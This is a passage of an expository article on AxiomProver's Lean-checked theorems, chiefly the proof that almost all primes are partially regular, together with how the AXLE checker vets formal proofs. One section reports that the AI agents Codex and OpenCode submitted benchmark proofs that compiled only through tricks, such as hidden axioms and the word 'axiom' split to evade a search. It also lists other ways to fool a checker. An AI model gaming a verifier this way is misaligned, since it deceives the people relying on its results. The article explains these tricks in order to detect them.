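This gives a partial form of the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture: for almost all primes p, the even-numbered pieces A₂, A₄, A₆, ... are trivial up to index √p/(log p)^α. For a typical prime near a million, with α = 1, this covers 36 of the nearly 500,000 even-numbered pieces. This conclusion doesn't need the harder half of the theorem, which Ribet proved, but that half shows that partial regularity is equivalent to the vanishing of the corresponding odd-numbered pieces. AxiomProver proved only the bound on the number of exceptional primes, and Chen and colleagues took the theorems about class groups from the literature.

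### Other consequences

The numerators of Bernoulli numbers also affect several other objects, as the prime 691 again shows. Ramanujan's numbers τ(n) are the coefficients of q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…, which is a modular form, a function with a very large group of symmetries. Modulo 691, τ(n) is congruent to the sum of the eleventh powers of the divisors of n. For example, τ(2) is −24 and the sum for n = 2 is 1 + 2¹¹ = 2,049, so they differ by 2,073 = 3 × 691.

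This is a congruence between a cusp form, whose coefficients are usually irregular, and an Eisenstein series, whose coefficients are sums of powers of divisors. Both forms have weight 12, and the congruence exists because 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂. If a prime p is partially regular, there is no congruence of this kind modulo p between forms with the full group of symmetries in any weight up to √p/(log p)^α.

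The K-groups of the integers, a sequence of groups studied in algebra, also depend on these numerators. For example, K₂₂ has 691 elements. An odd prime p can divide the size of K₄ₖ₋₂ only if it divides the numerator of B₂ₖ. So if p is partially regular, these K-groups contain no element of order p in the corresponding range.

The Kubota–Leopoldt p-adic L-functions are versions of the Riemann zeta function in which two numbers count as close if their difference is divisible by a high power of p. Bernoulli numbers determine some of their values. If p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, the L-function for index 2k has no zeros.

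### Where the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture stands

The full conjecture is still open. *Bernoulli numbers and the integer group determinants of Cₚ × Cₚ*, a paper from October 2026, treats it as an unproved assumption. Hart and colleagues confirmed it by computation for every prime below 2³¹.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because exceptions would be extremely rare even if each irregular index of p gave a nontrivial even-numbered piece with probability 1/p. Lawrence Washington described an argument of this kind, which gives only about one expected exception between 2³¹ and 10¹⁰⁰. Its assumption of randomness is doubtful, though. René Schoof's calculations suggest that the relevant class numbers tend to be much smaller than random ones, which favours the conjecture.

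*Density of Vanishing of Certain Eigenspaces of Cyclotomic Class Groups* (Guo and Tao, 2026) reviews which pieces are known to be trivial. Masato Kurihara proved in 1992 that Aₚ₋₃ is trivial for every p, and a recent proof that the K-group K₈ is trivial gives the same result for Aₚ₋₅. Christophe Soulé proved that, for each odd n ≥ 5, Aₚ₋ₙ is trivial when log p is larger than n^(224n⁴). For n = 7, p must be so large that its number of digits is itself a number with about 450,000 digits.

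When the index 2k is small, one can settle A₂ₖ for every prime at once, because only the finitely many primes that divide the numerator of B₂ₖ can make A₂ₖ nontrivial. Earlier work had done this up to A₃₂, and Guo and Tao add A₃₄. The numerator of B₃₄ is 17 × 151,628,697,551. Since 17 is regular, they had to check only the larger prime. The check took about three hours on a laptop and involved a product of nearly 76 billion factors.

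By contrast, the theorem on partial regularity allows a set of exceptional primes of density zero, but its range of indices grows with p. Guo and Tao prove another result of this type for primes p that leave remainder 5 on division by 8. For almost all such primes, they show that Aⱼ is trivial for indices including j = (p + 3)/4 and j = (3p + 1)/4. These two are about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the list, far beyond √p.

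Results for almost all primes do not rule out exceptions to the conjecture. In 2013, Bruno Anglès and Lenny Taelman found explicit counterexamples to a close analogue that uses polynomials over a finite field in place of whole numbers.

### How open the question was

Axiom Math's post about the result, *Primes* (2026), calls it "an open problem" and places it under the heading of a 350-year-old question. These descriptions fit the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem better than the theorem AxiomProver proved. Chen and colleagues posed the question themselves, so there was no record of failed attempts at it.

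Whether the theorem is new depends on earlier work on how irregular primes are distributed. *Irregular primes with respect to Genocchi numbers and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2018) lists much of this work, including papers by Leonard Carlitz, Hugh Montgomery and Tauno Metsänkylä, and the one by Luca, Pizarro-Madariaga and Pomerance. The best-known results show that many primes fail Kummer's full test, or that irregular primes occur outside certain residue classes. The AxiomProver theorem shows that few primes fail a much shorter test, and neither kind of result implies the other.

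No earlier statement of the same bound is known. In September 2026, Guo and Tao credited the result to Chen and colleagues and named no predecessor. Since both work on this part of number theory, this is some evidence that the result is new. But the proof is standard, so a specialist could have stated the bound as a remark in a paper on another subject, where it would be as easy to miss as Mirsky's theorem was.

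## How almost all primes were shown to be partially regular

The proof uses a whole number that is divisible by every prime up to X that fails the shortened test. Chen and colleagues estimate the size of this number. Its size limits how many primes can fail, because a number of a given size can have only so many different prime factors.

### Which primes count as exceptions

A prime p is an exception if it divides the numerator of some B₂ₖ whose index 2k is at most √p/(log p)^α. For p = 691 and α = 0.6, this limit is about 26.3/3.09 ≈ 8.5, so the test ends at B₈. Although 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂, it is not an exception because 12 is above the limit.

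For p = 3617 the limit is 60.14/3.53, or about 17.02, so the test includes B₁₆ = −3617/510, and 3617 is an exception. 3617 fails only narrowly, since with α = 0.63 the limit would be 15.98 and the test would end at B₁₄.

With α = 0.6, all odd primes below 1,500 pass automatically. Their tests end at B₁₀ or earlier, and the numerators through B₁₀ are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, ignoring signs. Only the prime 5 divides any of these, and it passes because its limit is below 2, which leaves nothing to check.

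### One product that contains every exception

Each prime has its own range of indices, which makes the exceptions awkward to count. But √p/(log p)^α increases with p for p above e^(2α), which is about 3.3 when α = 0.6. So, apart from a few small primes, the range for any p up to X lies inside the range for X.

Let 2m be the largest even number up to √X/(log X)^α, and let P be the product of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, B₂ₘ, ignoring signs. An exceptional prime up to X divides one of these numerators, so it divides P. (Chen and colleagues let the product run about twice as far, which changes only the constants.)

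For X = 10,000 and α = 0.6, the limit is 26.4, so P is the product of the 13 numerators from B₂ to B₂₆, or about 1.2 × 10³⁹. According to the factorizations in OEIS's *A326727*, P has 14 distinct prime factors, 11 of them below 10,000. Four of these are 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose tests include at most B₂. The other seven are as follows.

| Prime | Index of the numerator it divides | Limit of its own test | Exception? |
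|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 24 | 4.0 | No |
| 131 | 22 | 4.4 | No |
| 283 | 20 | 6.0 | No |
| 593 | 22 | 8.0 | No |
| 617 | 20 | 8.1 | No |
| 691 | 12 | 8.5 | No |
| 3617 | 16 | 17.0 | Yes |

The only exception up to 10,000 is 3617. Counting the prime factors of P includes every exception but overestimates how many there are.

### How large the numerators are

For larger X nobody can factor all the numerators, but their size is easy to estimate. Leonhard Euler found a formula for the sums ζ(2k) = 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + …, which one can rearrange as

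|B₂ₖ| = 2 × (2k)! × ζ(2k)/(2π)²ᵏ.

For k = 1 the sum is π²/6, and it quickly approaches 1 as k grows. For B₁₆ the formula gives 2 × 16!/(2π)¹⁶ ≈ 7.092, which matches 3617/510. The first few Bernoulli numbers are small, but the factorial eventually grows much faster than the power of 2π, so B₁₀₀ is about −2.8 × 10⁷⁸.

Multiplying a Bernoulli number by its denominator gives its numerator. In 1840, Karl von Staudt and Thomas Clausen independently found that the denominator of B₂ₖ is the product of all primes ℓ for which ℓ − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₆, the divisors of 16 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17. All of these except 9 are prime, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 5 × 17 = 510.

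Their theorem is in fact more precise: adding 1/ℓ to B₂ₖ for each of these primes gives a whole number. For B₁₆,

−3617/510 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/17 = −6.

The proof needs only a crude consequence of the theorem. The primes in the denominator are all different and none is larger than 2k + 1, so the denominator is at most (2k + 1)!. Since ζ(2k) is less than 2, the numerator of B₂ₖ is at most

4 × (2k)! × (2k + 1)!/(2π)²ᵏ.

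For B₁₆, this replaces the denominator 510 with 17!, which is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. The loose bound is good enough because only its logarithm matters. For large k, that logarithm is about twice the logarithm of the true numerator, which changes only the constant.

The logarithm of n! is at most n log n, so the logarithm of the numerator is at most a constant times k log(2k). Adding these logarithms for k = 1, 2, …, m gives log P. Because 1 + 2 + … + m is about m²/2, log P is at most a constant times m² log m.

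### How many primes fit into the product

In the example with X = 10,000, P is smaller than the product of the first 27 primes, which is about 2.4 × 10⁴⁰, so P has at most 26 distinct prime factors. This shows, without factoring P, that at most 26 of the 1,229 primes up to 10,000 are exceptions.

For a general bound, suppose a number n has t distinct prime factors. In increasing order they are at least 2, 3, 4, …, t + 1, so n is at least (t + 1)!. The logarithm of this factorial is roughly t log t, so t is at most a constant times log n/log log n. This comparison with a factorial is enough to prove the bound, but Chen and colleagues derive it from the prime number theorem, which describes how many primes there are up to X. Axiom Math lists that theorem among the standard tools its system had to use.

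Now let n = P. Since x/log x increases for large x, we can replace log P by its upper bound, a constant times m² log m. The logarithm of that bound is about 2 log m, so the factors of log m cancel, and P has at most a constant times m² distinct prime factors.

The choice of m ensures that m² is at most X/(4(log X)^(2α)). The number of exceptions up to X is therefore at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α), as the theorem states. As a share of the primes up to X, this tends to zero as X grows.

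A shorter way to finish avoids counting the prime factors of a general number. There are fewer than √X primes up to √X, so even if all of them were exceptions, their number would be negligible compared with X/(log X)^(2α). Each exception above √X contributes at least log √X = (log X)/2 to log P, so there are at most 2 log P/log X such exceptions. Because m is less than √X, log m is less than (log X)/2, and the logarithms cancel again, leaving a bound of a constant times m².

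With X = 10,000, each exception above 100 contributes a factor of more than 100 to P. Since P is below 10⁴⁰, there are at most 19 such exceptions. Counting all 24 odd primes below 100 as possible exceptions gives a bound of 43. This is weaker than the bound of 26, but it doesn't require knowing how large a product of distinct primes must be.

### The constant 10

The exponent α affects the bound only through the size of m, so a single constant times m² should work for every α. Chen and colleagues don't calculate this constant in their written proof, but AxiomProver's second run produced the value 10. How large X must be before the bound holds can depend on α.

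To handle the denominators, the system derived the von Staudt–Clausen theorem itself in the first run. In the second, it proved only that the denominator of B₂ₖ is at most the product of all primes up to 2k + 1. This is enough because that product is less than 4²ᵏ⁺¹, which is much smaller than (2k)! when k is large. For the second run, Axiom's mathematicians had supplied a library of Lean proofs about the prime number theorem, maintained by Alex Kontorovich, but the system did not need it.

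The constant 10 is larger than necessary. By Euler's formula, the logarithm of the numerator of B₂ₖ is about 2k log k for large k, so log P is about m² log m, which is at most (1/8) × log X × X/(log X)^(2α). The shorter argument also works with X^0.99 in place of √X, because the primes up to X^0.99 are still negligible and each larger exception contributes at least 0.99 log X to log P. So there are at most about (1/8) × X/(log X)^(2α) exceptions. Moving the exponent 0.99 closer to 1 gives any constant above 1/8.

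For X = 10,000 and α = 0.6, the formula with the constant 10 gives an upper bound of 6,964 exceptions, while the actual product gives 26.

### Why the range ends near the square root

The bound on the number of exceptions grows with the square of the length of the range. If the test for primes near X ran up to index X^0.6, the bound would be about X^1.2, which is more than the number of whole numbers up to X. To be useful, the bound must be small compared with X/log X, so the length of the range must be small compared with √(X/log X), which is where the condition α > 1/2 comes from.

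At α = 1/2, the bound on the number of exceptions is a fixed share of all primes, close to 1/8. The argument therefore proves that roughly seven eighths of primes are partially regular, but not that almost all are.

The argument gives such a weak bound because it uses only the size of the numerators. When k is near √X, the numerator of B₂ₖ is large enough to be a product of about k primes just below X, so the bound has to allow for that many. A random number of the same size has, on average, only about 0.69 prime factors between √X and X, and most of its size comes from much larger primes. For instance, the numerator of B₃₆ is large enough to have nine different three-digit prime factors, but it is the prime number 26,315,271,553,053,477,373.

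A proof for a longer range would therefore need to show that the numerators don't have unusually many prime factors of moderate size. Euler's formula and the von Staudt–Clausen theorem give no such information.

Luca, Pizarro-Madariaga and Pomerance had already used the same methods in *On the counting function of irregular primes* for the opposite problem, showing that there are many irregular primes. They also multiply numerators together and bound their size with Euler's formula and the von Staudt–Clausen theorem. They use the numerators of B₂ₙ/(2n), whose prime factors are all irregular, so they need the product to have many different prime factors.

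Size alone can't prove that, because a huge number may be a power of a single small prime. Luca and colleagues had to use a deep theorem about how close a nonzero combination of logarithms can be to zero, and their lower bound still grows extremely slowly. An upper bound on the number of prime factors is much easier to prove, which partly explains why the argument for partial regularity is so short.

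### How many exceptions there probably are

Suppose, as in the random model, that p divides each numerator with probability 1/p. Then a prime p fails the shortened test with probability about 1/(2√p(log p)^α). Adding these probabilities over all primes up to X gives roughly √X/(log X)^(1 + α) exceptions, which is less than the square root of the theorem's bound. For α = 0.6, the model predicts fewer than 6,000 exceptions among the 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion.

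The first numerators are too small to behave randomly. If we leave out those up to B₁₀, the model predicts about 0.8 exceptions up to 10,000. There is one, though a single exception is little evidence.

Under the model, the square root appears to have no special importance for the primes themselves. If the test ran up to index p/log log p, for example, a prime would fail with probability about 1/(2 log log p), which still tends to zero, though extremely slowly. A fixed share of primes should fail only when the test covers a fixed share of Kummer's list. The full test covers the whole list, and 39% of primes should fail it.

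Most of the numerical support for the model comes from the full test. Hart and colleagues compared the number of primes below 2³¹ that fail Kummer's test once, twice, three times and so on with the model's predictions. A standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.055, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that they looked further. They divided the primes into 16 intervals and repeated the statistical test on each. Only one interval gave a p-value below 0.05, about what one would expect by chance.

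This is good evidence for the model over the whole list, but weak evidence for it at the small indices that matter for partial regularity. For a prime near two billion, the shortened test with α = 0.6 covers only about 3,500 of the billion or so numerators in Kummer's list, so an unusual pattern among them would hardly affect the totals.

Hart and colleagues also found that the prime 1,767,218,027 divides nine of its numerators, more than any other prime below 2³¹. The shortened test with α = 0.6 covers indices only up to about 6,700, and the smallest of the nine indices is 63,562,190, so this prime is partially regular.

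## What AxiomProver was given, what it returned and what Lean checked

AxiomProver produced all four proofs by the same procedure. People wrote each problem in ordinary mathematical language and added a one-line file specifying Lean version 4.26.0. AxiomProver returned two files, `problem.lean` with the formal statement and `solution.lean` with the proof. People then wrote the papers without using AI. The files are publicly available on GitHub, where Axiom keeps one repository per problem: AxiomMath/parity-differential for the Chen–Gendron conjecture, AxiomMath/fel-polynomial, AxiomMath/dead-ends and AxiomMath/partial-regularity.

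### What people contributed

AxiomProver's instructions were short. For Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues gave it a task file with one sentence, "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." For the problem on dead ends, the task file told it only to read the problem text. Most of the human preparation went into the problem texts. According to Axiom, the text for Fel's conjecture defined the gaps, the numerator Q, the numbers Kₚ and the polynomials Tₙ, so AxiomProver could work without Fel's papers.

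AxiomProver worked on the Chen–Gendron conjecture in two stages. In the first, it received only the conjecture, with no mention of Chen and Gendron, geometry or Jacobi symbols. It connected the problem to the Jacobi symbol (2/k) and reduced it to the identity Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n). In the second, Dawei Chen and colleagues gave it this identity as a new problem, and it wrote the Lean files. They gave no hints or corrections while it wrote them, but they had decided which part of the argument it should formalize.

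People also chose the problems. Axiom's mathematicians picked Fel's conjecture and the dead-end problem partly because they expected Mathlib to contain enough of the necessary background. The four papers describe successful runs and don't report how many problems AxiomProver failed to solve, so we can't use them to estimate its success rate. They don't report the computing cost either. Ken Ono told Axios that in some cases the system had gone from an open problem to a complete checked proof in roughly 24 hours.

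Writing the papers took work because a Lean file spells out every conversion, side condition and case, and often follows whatever route is easiest with the library. Chen and colleagues say they had to work through the code on partially regular primes and reconstruct its ideas before they could explain them.

### How much of each result Lean checked

| Problem | Who chose it | Did the problem text contain the answer? | What Lean checked | What lies outside the Lean proof |
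|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Dawei Chen, who raised it with Ken Ono in January 2026 | Yes | The identity for Nₖ(n) | The parity of Fₖ(a) and all the geometry |
| Fel's conjecture | Axiom's mathematicians | Yes | The formula for every Kₚ | The theory linking Q to syzygies |
| Dead ends | Axiom's mathematicians | No | The density formula in every base | The decimal value 1.317 × 10⁻⁹ |
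| Partially regular primes | Axiom's mathematicians, who also posed it | Yes, apart from the value of the constant C | The bound on the number of exceptions | The consequences for class groups, modular forms and K-groups |

Lean checked a smaller share of the argument for the Chen–Gendron conjecture than for the other three problems. The formal theorem does not cover whether Nₖ(n) is even or odd. That step needs the parity rule for Fₖ(a), which the paper proves in prose using the results of Eisenstein and of Gauss and Schering. Dawei Chen and colleagues left this part out because formalizing the two classical results would have taken additional work, and they wanted to test the discovery of new proofs. The direct calculation of the parity needs neither result, so formalizing the full conjecture would probably have taken little more effort.

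Their July 2026 revision is much clearer about this limit. In the abstract, they now stress that Lean checked the identity and not the results on k-differentials, and in the appendix they print and explain the formal statement. But in the appendix they also describe the identity as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture, which is too strong a claim. The identity holds for k = 9 and n = 2, where the conjecture's parity rule fails, so the identity alone cannot imply the rule.

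For Fel's conjecture, the formal proof covers the whole formula. The alternating sums Cₙ depend only on the coefficients of Q, so Chen and colleagues defined them from those coefficients, without a formal theory of syzygies. They call this definition "somewhat ad hoc" but sufficient for the proof. Interpreting the result as a theorem about syzygies still requires the standard result that the exponents in Q are the degrees of the syzygies.

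In the dead-end problem, AxiomProver had to add its own formula to `problem.lean` before proving it. Chen and colleagues obtained the decimal value in base 10 by a separate numerical calculation. The problem text required only the density, with an error that grows more slowly than X, but the paper's written proof also gives the more precise error term O(X/√(log X)).

For partially regular primes, the system had to prove whatever it needed that Mathlib lacked. Its solution has about 3,500 lines, and more than 1,000 of them establish what the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a result from 1840, implies about the denominators of Bernoulli numbers. The paper cites a textbook for this. The length of a formal proof is therefore a poor guide to its originality. Axiom concluded from the Fel project that the quality and breadth of the shared library limit such work more often than the AI does.

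### Comparing the formal statement with the problem

Since AxiomProver also wrote the formal statement, a person has to compare it with the original problem. For the Chen–Gendron identity this takes only a few minutes. The Lean code sets m = (k − 1)/2 and uses the following expressions, where `p.1` and `p.2` stand for b₁ and b₂.

| Lean expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Finset.Icc 1 m` | The whole numbers from 1 to m, the range for b₁ and b₂ |
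| `m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2` | b₁ + b₂ is at least (k + 1)/2 |
| `p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k` | b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k |
| `(a * i + m) / k` | ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋, one term of Fₖ(a) |

The first three rows define Nₖ(n), and adding up the last expression for i from 1 to m gives Fₖ(a). The theorem then states that Nₖ(n) equals Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) for every odd k ≥ 3, if neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. (In `solution.lean`, an underscore before the names of the two assumptions about common factors marks them as unused.)

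The slash in the last row is the first pitfall. Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 9/11 is 0 and 11/11 is 1. That is correct here because Fₖ(a) is a sum of floors, but it would cause an error in Fel's formula for K₁, which includes the term (σ₁/2)G₀. For the semigroup ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, this term is 7.5 × 4 = 30, but natural-number division would turn 15/2 into 7 and give 28. A correct formal version of Fel's conjecture therefore has to use fractions.

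The second pitfall is subtraction, because Lean replaces a negative difference of natural numbers with 0. If Fₖ(n + 1) were smaller than Fₖ(n), a formula that subtracted them as natural numbers would wrongly give a count of 0 instead of a negative number, and the mistake might go unnoticed. AxiomProver's statement avoids this by converting the sums to integers before subtracting. Fₖ(n + 1) is never smaller than Fₖ(n), so both versions would be true, but the conversion saves the reader from having to check this. The definition m = (k − 1)/2 also subtracts and divides natural numbers, but both operations are exact because k is odd and at least 3.

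The one remaining difference from the conjecture is that Chen and Gendron allow n to be any integer, while the Lean theorem covers only natural numbers. This doesn't weaken the result, because Nₖ(n) depends only on the remainder of n modulo k, and every negative integer has the same remainder as some natural number.

The other problems need different checks. In the theorem on partially regular primes, the constant C may depend on α, but it must work for all large X. If a formal statement let C depend on X too, it would be trivially true, since one could choose a large enough C for each X. For dead ends, the formula for the density needs checking, because a system could simply define the density as the limit of D(X)/X, and the theorem would then assert only that the limit exists. AxiomProver instead gave the alternating sum of Euler products, which one can evaluate.

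None of these checks covers the text of the papers. The paper on Fel's conjecture prints the definition of Cₙ with all its signs reversed, although the Lean proof is correct.

### What AXLE adds, and where it stops

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem it is supposed to prove. The simplest way is to use `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, though with a warning. A file can also add its own axiom or redefine a familiar symbol. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Axiom Lean Engine (AXLE), the service Axiom built to catch such cases.

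Its tool `verify_proof` compares a proof with a separate file containing the formal statement. It rejects the proof if

- it contains `sorry`,
- its theorem differs from the formal statement,
- it relies on any axiom other than three standard ones from Lean's own library, or
- it uses code marked as unsafe, which can bypass the kernel.

One example file defines a command called `totally_safe_decl` that secretly adds a false axiom, then uses it to prove 1 = 2. Another redefines the square root of a number as the number itself and proves that √4 = 4. Both files compile, but `verify_proof` rejects them.

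On the FormalQualBench test, the AI coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted proofs that compiled only because of similar tricks. One submission assembled the word "axiom" from "ax" and "iom", so a search of the file for the full word would have found nothing.

Dawei Chen and colleagues used AXLE to confirm that, for the Chen–Gendron identity, `solution.lean` proves the statement in `problem.lean` without `sorry` and with only the three standard axioms. AxiomProver wrote both files, so this check cannot detect a mistranslation of the original problem. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) announced on 5 March that AXLE was free for anyone to use, and said Axiom had already used it in its work on Fel's conjecture and on partially regular primes.

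AXLE assumes that the kernel checked every theorem in a file, but a program written in Lean can insert a theorem directly and switch off the check. Xin and colleagues show a file that inserts a "proof" of a false statement this way, and `verify_proof` accepts it. They deliberately left this gap open for speed. Lean's *Comparator* and another program called SafeVerify do check every declaration again, and Comparator can also run a second kernel as a cross-check.

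The stricter programs are much slower. On 1,000 proofs from AXLE's everyday use, the median time was about 1 second for AXLE, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 of the proofs and agreed with AXLE on every one. But both rejected 880 of those, so only 58 proofs tested whether AXLE accepts proofs it should reject. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that AXLE accepted, but only because of how Lean names private helper lemmas.

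Readers can now check two of the four results without relying on Axiom's own checker. Chen and colleagues have updated the Fel files and the files on partially regular primes to Lean 4.34.0-rc2 and added instructions for running Comparator. The files on dead ends still used Lean 4.26.0 in May 2026.

The newer version is also safer. The release notes for Lean 4.33 list fixes for bugs that could have let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Some of these bugs also affected Comparator. The bugs are unlikely to matter for the four results, because each has a human proof that a reader can follow without trusting any software.

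### Peer review

Referees can check things that Lean can't, such as the prose arguments, whether the result matches the original question and whether it is new. For example, Lean could not have revealed that Mirsky had already settled the dead-end problem.

Of the four papers, only the July revision of the paper on the Chen–Gendron conjecture and the paper on Fel's conjecture thank referees. The February version of the paper on partially regular primes thanks three mathematicians for comments, including Ken Ribet, whose theorem it uses. The dead-end paper will not go to a journal.

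Axios does not name the five journals that had accepted AxiomProver papers by late May 2026, or the papers themselves. Axiom had more papers under review at the time. At most three of the four February papers can be among those accepted, and the one on Fel's conjecture is the most likely to be. The revised Chen–Gendron paper is dated 7 July, so it may still have been under review in May.

### AxiomProver since February

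In February, AxiomProver found the proofs and people explained them, but this division of labour has shifted in Axiom's later projects. Axiom's list of selected publications describes nine results from September and October 2026, and for seven of them it gives AxiomProver's role as formalizing or verifying the work. These results are much more advanced than the February ones, so Lean proofs that assume published theorems remain common. In September, for example, AxiomProver checked a proof of the HJO conjecture, which extends the classical Rogers–Ramanujan identities, but assumed that two results from the literature are correct.

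One October project, on the Collatz conjecture, is closer to the February experiments. The conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. AxiomProver was asked to formalize and improve this theorem, and it developed a refinement by itself, with an explicit lower bound for the proportion. The bound is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the range of starting values grows.

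Formalization has also revealed errors in published mathematics. In October, Axiom's engineers were working on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, part of the classification of finite simple groups, when they found counterexamples to a claim in a published proof. Other proofs of the theorem were unaffected, and the company's mathematicians developed a new one, which they formalized with AxiomProver.

In the same month, AxiomProver formalized a proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize Riemann's function to other number systems. The theorem rules out zeros in a band of width 1/32 along the edge of the region where they could lie. The next day, Manjul Bhargava used it to make progress on Artin's conjecture about primitive roots, numbers whose powers give every nonzero remainder when divided by a prime. In December, Axiom added a paper on the extended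 Riemann hypothesis for the Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields, one class of these number systems.
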